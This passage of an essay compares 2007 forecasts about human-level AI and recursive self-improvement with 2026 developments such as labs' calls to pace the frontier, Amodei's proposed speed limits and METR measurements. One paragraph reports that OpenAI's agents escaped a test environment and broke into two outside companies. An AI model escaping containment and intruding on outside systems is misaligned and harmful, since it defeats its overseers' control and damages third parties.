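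The reasoning is correct, but the drug company knows its failure rate from many earlier trials. Nobody had a comparable record for AGI, so the student's method could justify spending a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the probability guessed. jfehlinger did not pursue this objection, but told the student that it was unhealthy to expect to affect the chance of human extinction, and suggested a mood stabiliser.

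When asked for a technical argument, the critic jfehlinger recommended the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that written facts and rules could not capture everyday know-how. To recognise a chair, for example, a person draws on a background that includes the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and the fact that people get tired. When experts discussed Dreyfus's first report at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, some called it "sinister" and "dishonest". Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but today's models learn from examples, so his objection doesn't directly apply to them.

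### Scoring the forecasts

People in 2007 also made predictions about when AI would reach human level, and some of these can now be scored.

| Forecaster | Forecast in 2007 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Voss | AI "almost certainly in less than 10 years", and quite likely in less than five | Wrong |
| Richard Loosemore | Human-level AGI might arrive in the coming decade | It did not, but "might" makes this hard to score |
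| The anonymous student | Extremely unlikely within 10 years, but possible within a few decades for a project with enough talent and money | Right about the first 10 years, and the rest looks good |
| Ray Kurzweil | Before 2030 | Still open, but looks good |
| Bruce Klein's respondents | About half gave a date before 2050 | Still open |

Voss and Loosemore each relied on their own approach to AGI, and both were too optimistic. The student looked at how little decades of investment had achieved and made the better short-term forecast. The student thought organisations such as Google and Microsoft might one day gather the necessary talent. The student also gave Goertzel's Novamente design a chance of well under 1 percent of becoming the core of a human-level AI.

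Klein, the futurist who had helped organise the 2006 workshop, asked people online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, he got 888 responses from "friends" but didn't say who they were. A futurist's friends are a poor sample of informed opinion. The student wanted a professional survey of AI researchers, like earlier surveys of climate scientists, and researchers have since carried out several.

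Hanson erred in the other direction. In a later blog post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that at past rates of progress a typical branch of AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level. A field that covers 5 to 10 percent of the distance in 20 years would need 200 to 400 years to cover all of it at a constant pace. But the pace changed, and in mathematics AI crossed most of the human range in about five years.

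Even Hanson's three-century estimate allowed for rapid progress at the end. An economy that doubles every 15 years doubles 20 times in three centuries. If brain emulations arrived halfway through, the economy then doubled every month, and AI progress kept pace with it, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. Hanson therefore disagreed with the Singularity Institute partly about which technology would set off the rapid growth.

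### Who makes the argument now

Heads of large AI companies now make arguments that mostly came from small groups in 2007. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his provisional estimate for "minimal AGI", by which he means, roughly, a machine that can do the mental tasks expected of a typical person.

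A typical person cannot do AI research, so a minimal AGI might not be able to either. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard. He expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), and has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. A machine that passed would surely meet Hall's threshold for self-improvement. But both estimates are about when AGI will arrive, like most of the replies to Hanson in 2007.

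Other statements from 2026 are about self-improvement itself. In June Anthropic asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

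Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives had signed the open letter. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow development if that became necessary. As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter did not call for an immediate slowdown.

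The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into two outside companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually a supporter of rapid development, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The break-in is evidence that developers cannot fully control their systems, but it is not evidence about whether those systems can improve themselves.

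Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave both reasons for slowing down. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This was a prediction in 2007, but Amodei presented it as already happening.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considers stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. He would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’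 on AI* (2026).

Such a wait weakens premise 6, that the cycle of improvement runs fast. In Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, each generation takes half as long as the last. But with a 14-day wait, models that each help build the next cannot appear more often than once every 14 days, however fast the AIs work. Older models can continue doing research during the wait, so progress does not stop.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14 days wholly inadequate. He compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. Häggström supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models might reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days under Anthropic's rule total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law total 12 to 18 months. Amodei had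 written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the proposed law might be enough, but Anthropic's rule falls far short.

Other critics object that the companies would benefit from the rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported early in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for example through rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks had already suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which drew attention to AI risk, was "orchestrated".

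In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a more careful version of the argument. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but asked whether the industry should police itself.

Karpf's question matters for anyone writing the rules, but neither he nor Sacks shows that Amodei is wrong about self-improvement. A company can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right about the danger. The charge of regulatory capture also fits the 14-day wait badly, because that rule restricts only Anthropic, though it fits better with laws that would apply to everyone. The critics of 2007 attributed belief in an explosion to a need for meaning and those of 2026 attribute it to profit, and both explanations are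 good reasons to look for evidence from someone else.

### Evidence that did not exist in 2007

Outsiders can now measure AI progress regularly. METR gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. The horizon would take a little over four years to grow from one hour to one working month at the older rate, and less than three at the newer one.

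Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching eight-hour tasks by August. Measured progress was only somewhat faster than before, so he revised his forecast. The commenter of 2011 had found this kind of test missing. Nobody in Hanson's thread could have run one, because there was no agreed measure of progress towards AGI.

People also score forecasts systematically. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18 months.

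The builders of 2025 forecast much better than Voss had in 2007. One likely reason is that they could see their own unreleased models and extend trends in working systems, while Voss had only a design. But 18 months is a short period, and a good record of predicting the next model is weak evidence about what happens once AI does all the research.

The most important new evidence comes from inside the companies, where AI already does part of the work of improving AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei pointed out that models could hardly program at all four years earlier but now do most of the leading companies' programming. This does not show that AI's help caused the acceleration he described in September, because the companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people. Researchers would need to know how much computing power and human labour went into each advance to separate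 these causes, and companies keep most of those figures secret.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Amodei has proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. He says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 US government document, recommends similar steps for the whole industry. The evaluators would mainly check safety, but with the right records they could also test whether each model makes the next one easier to build.
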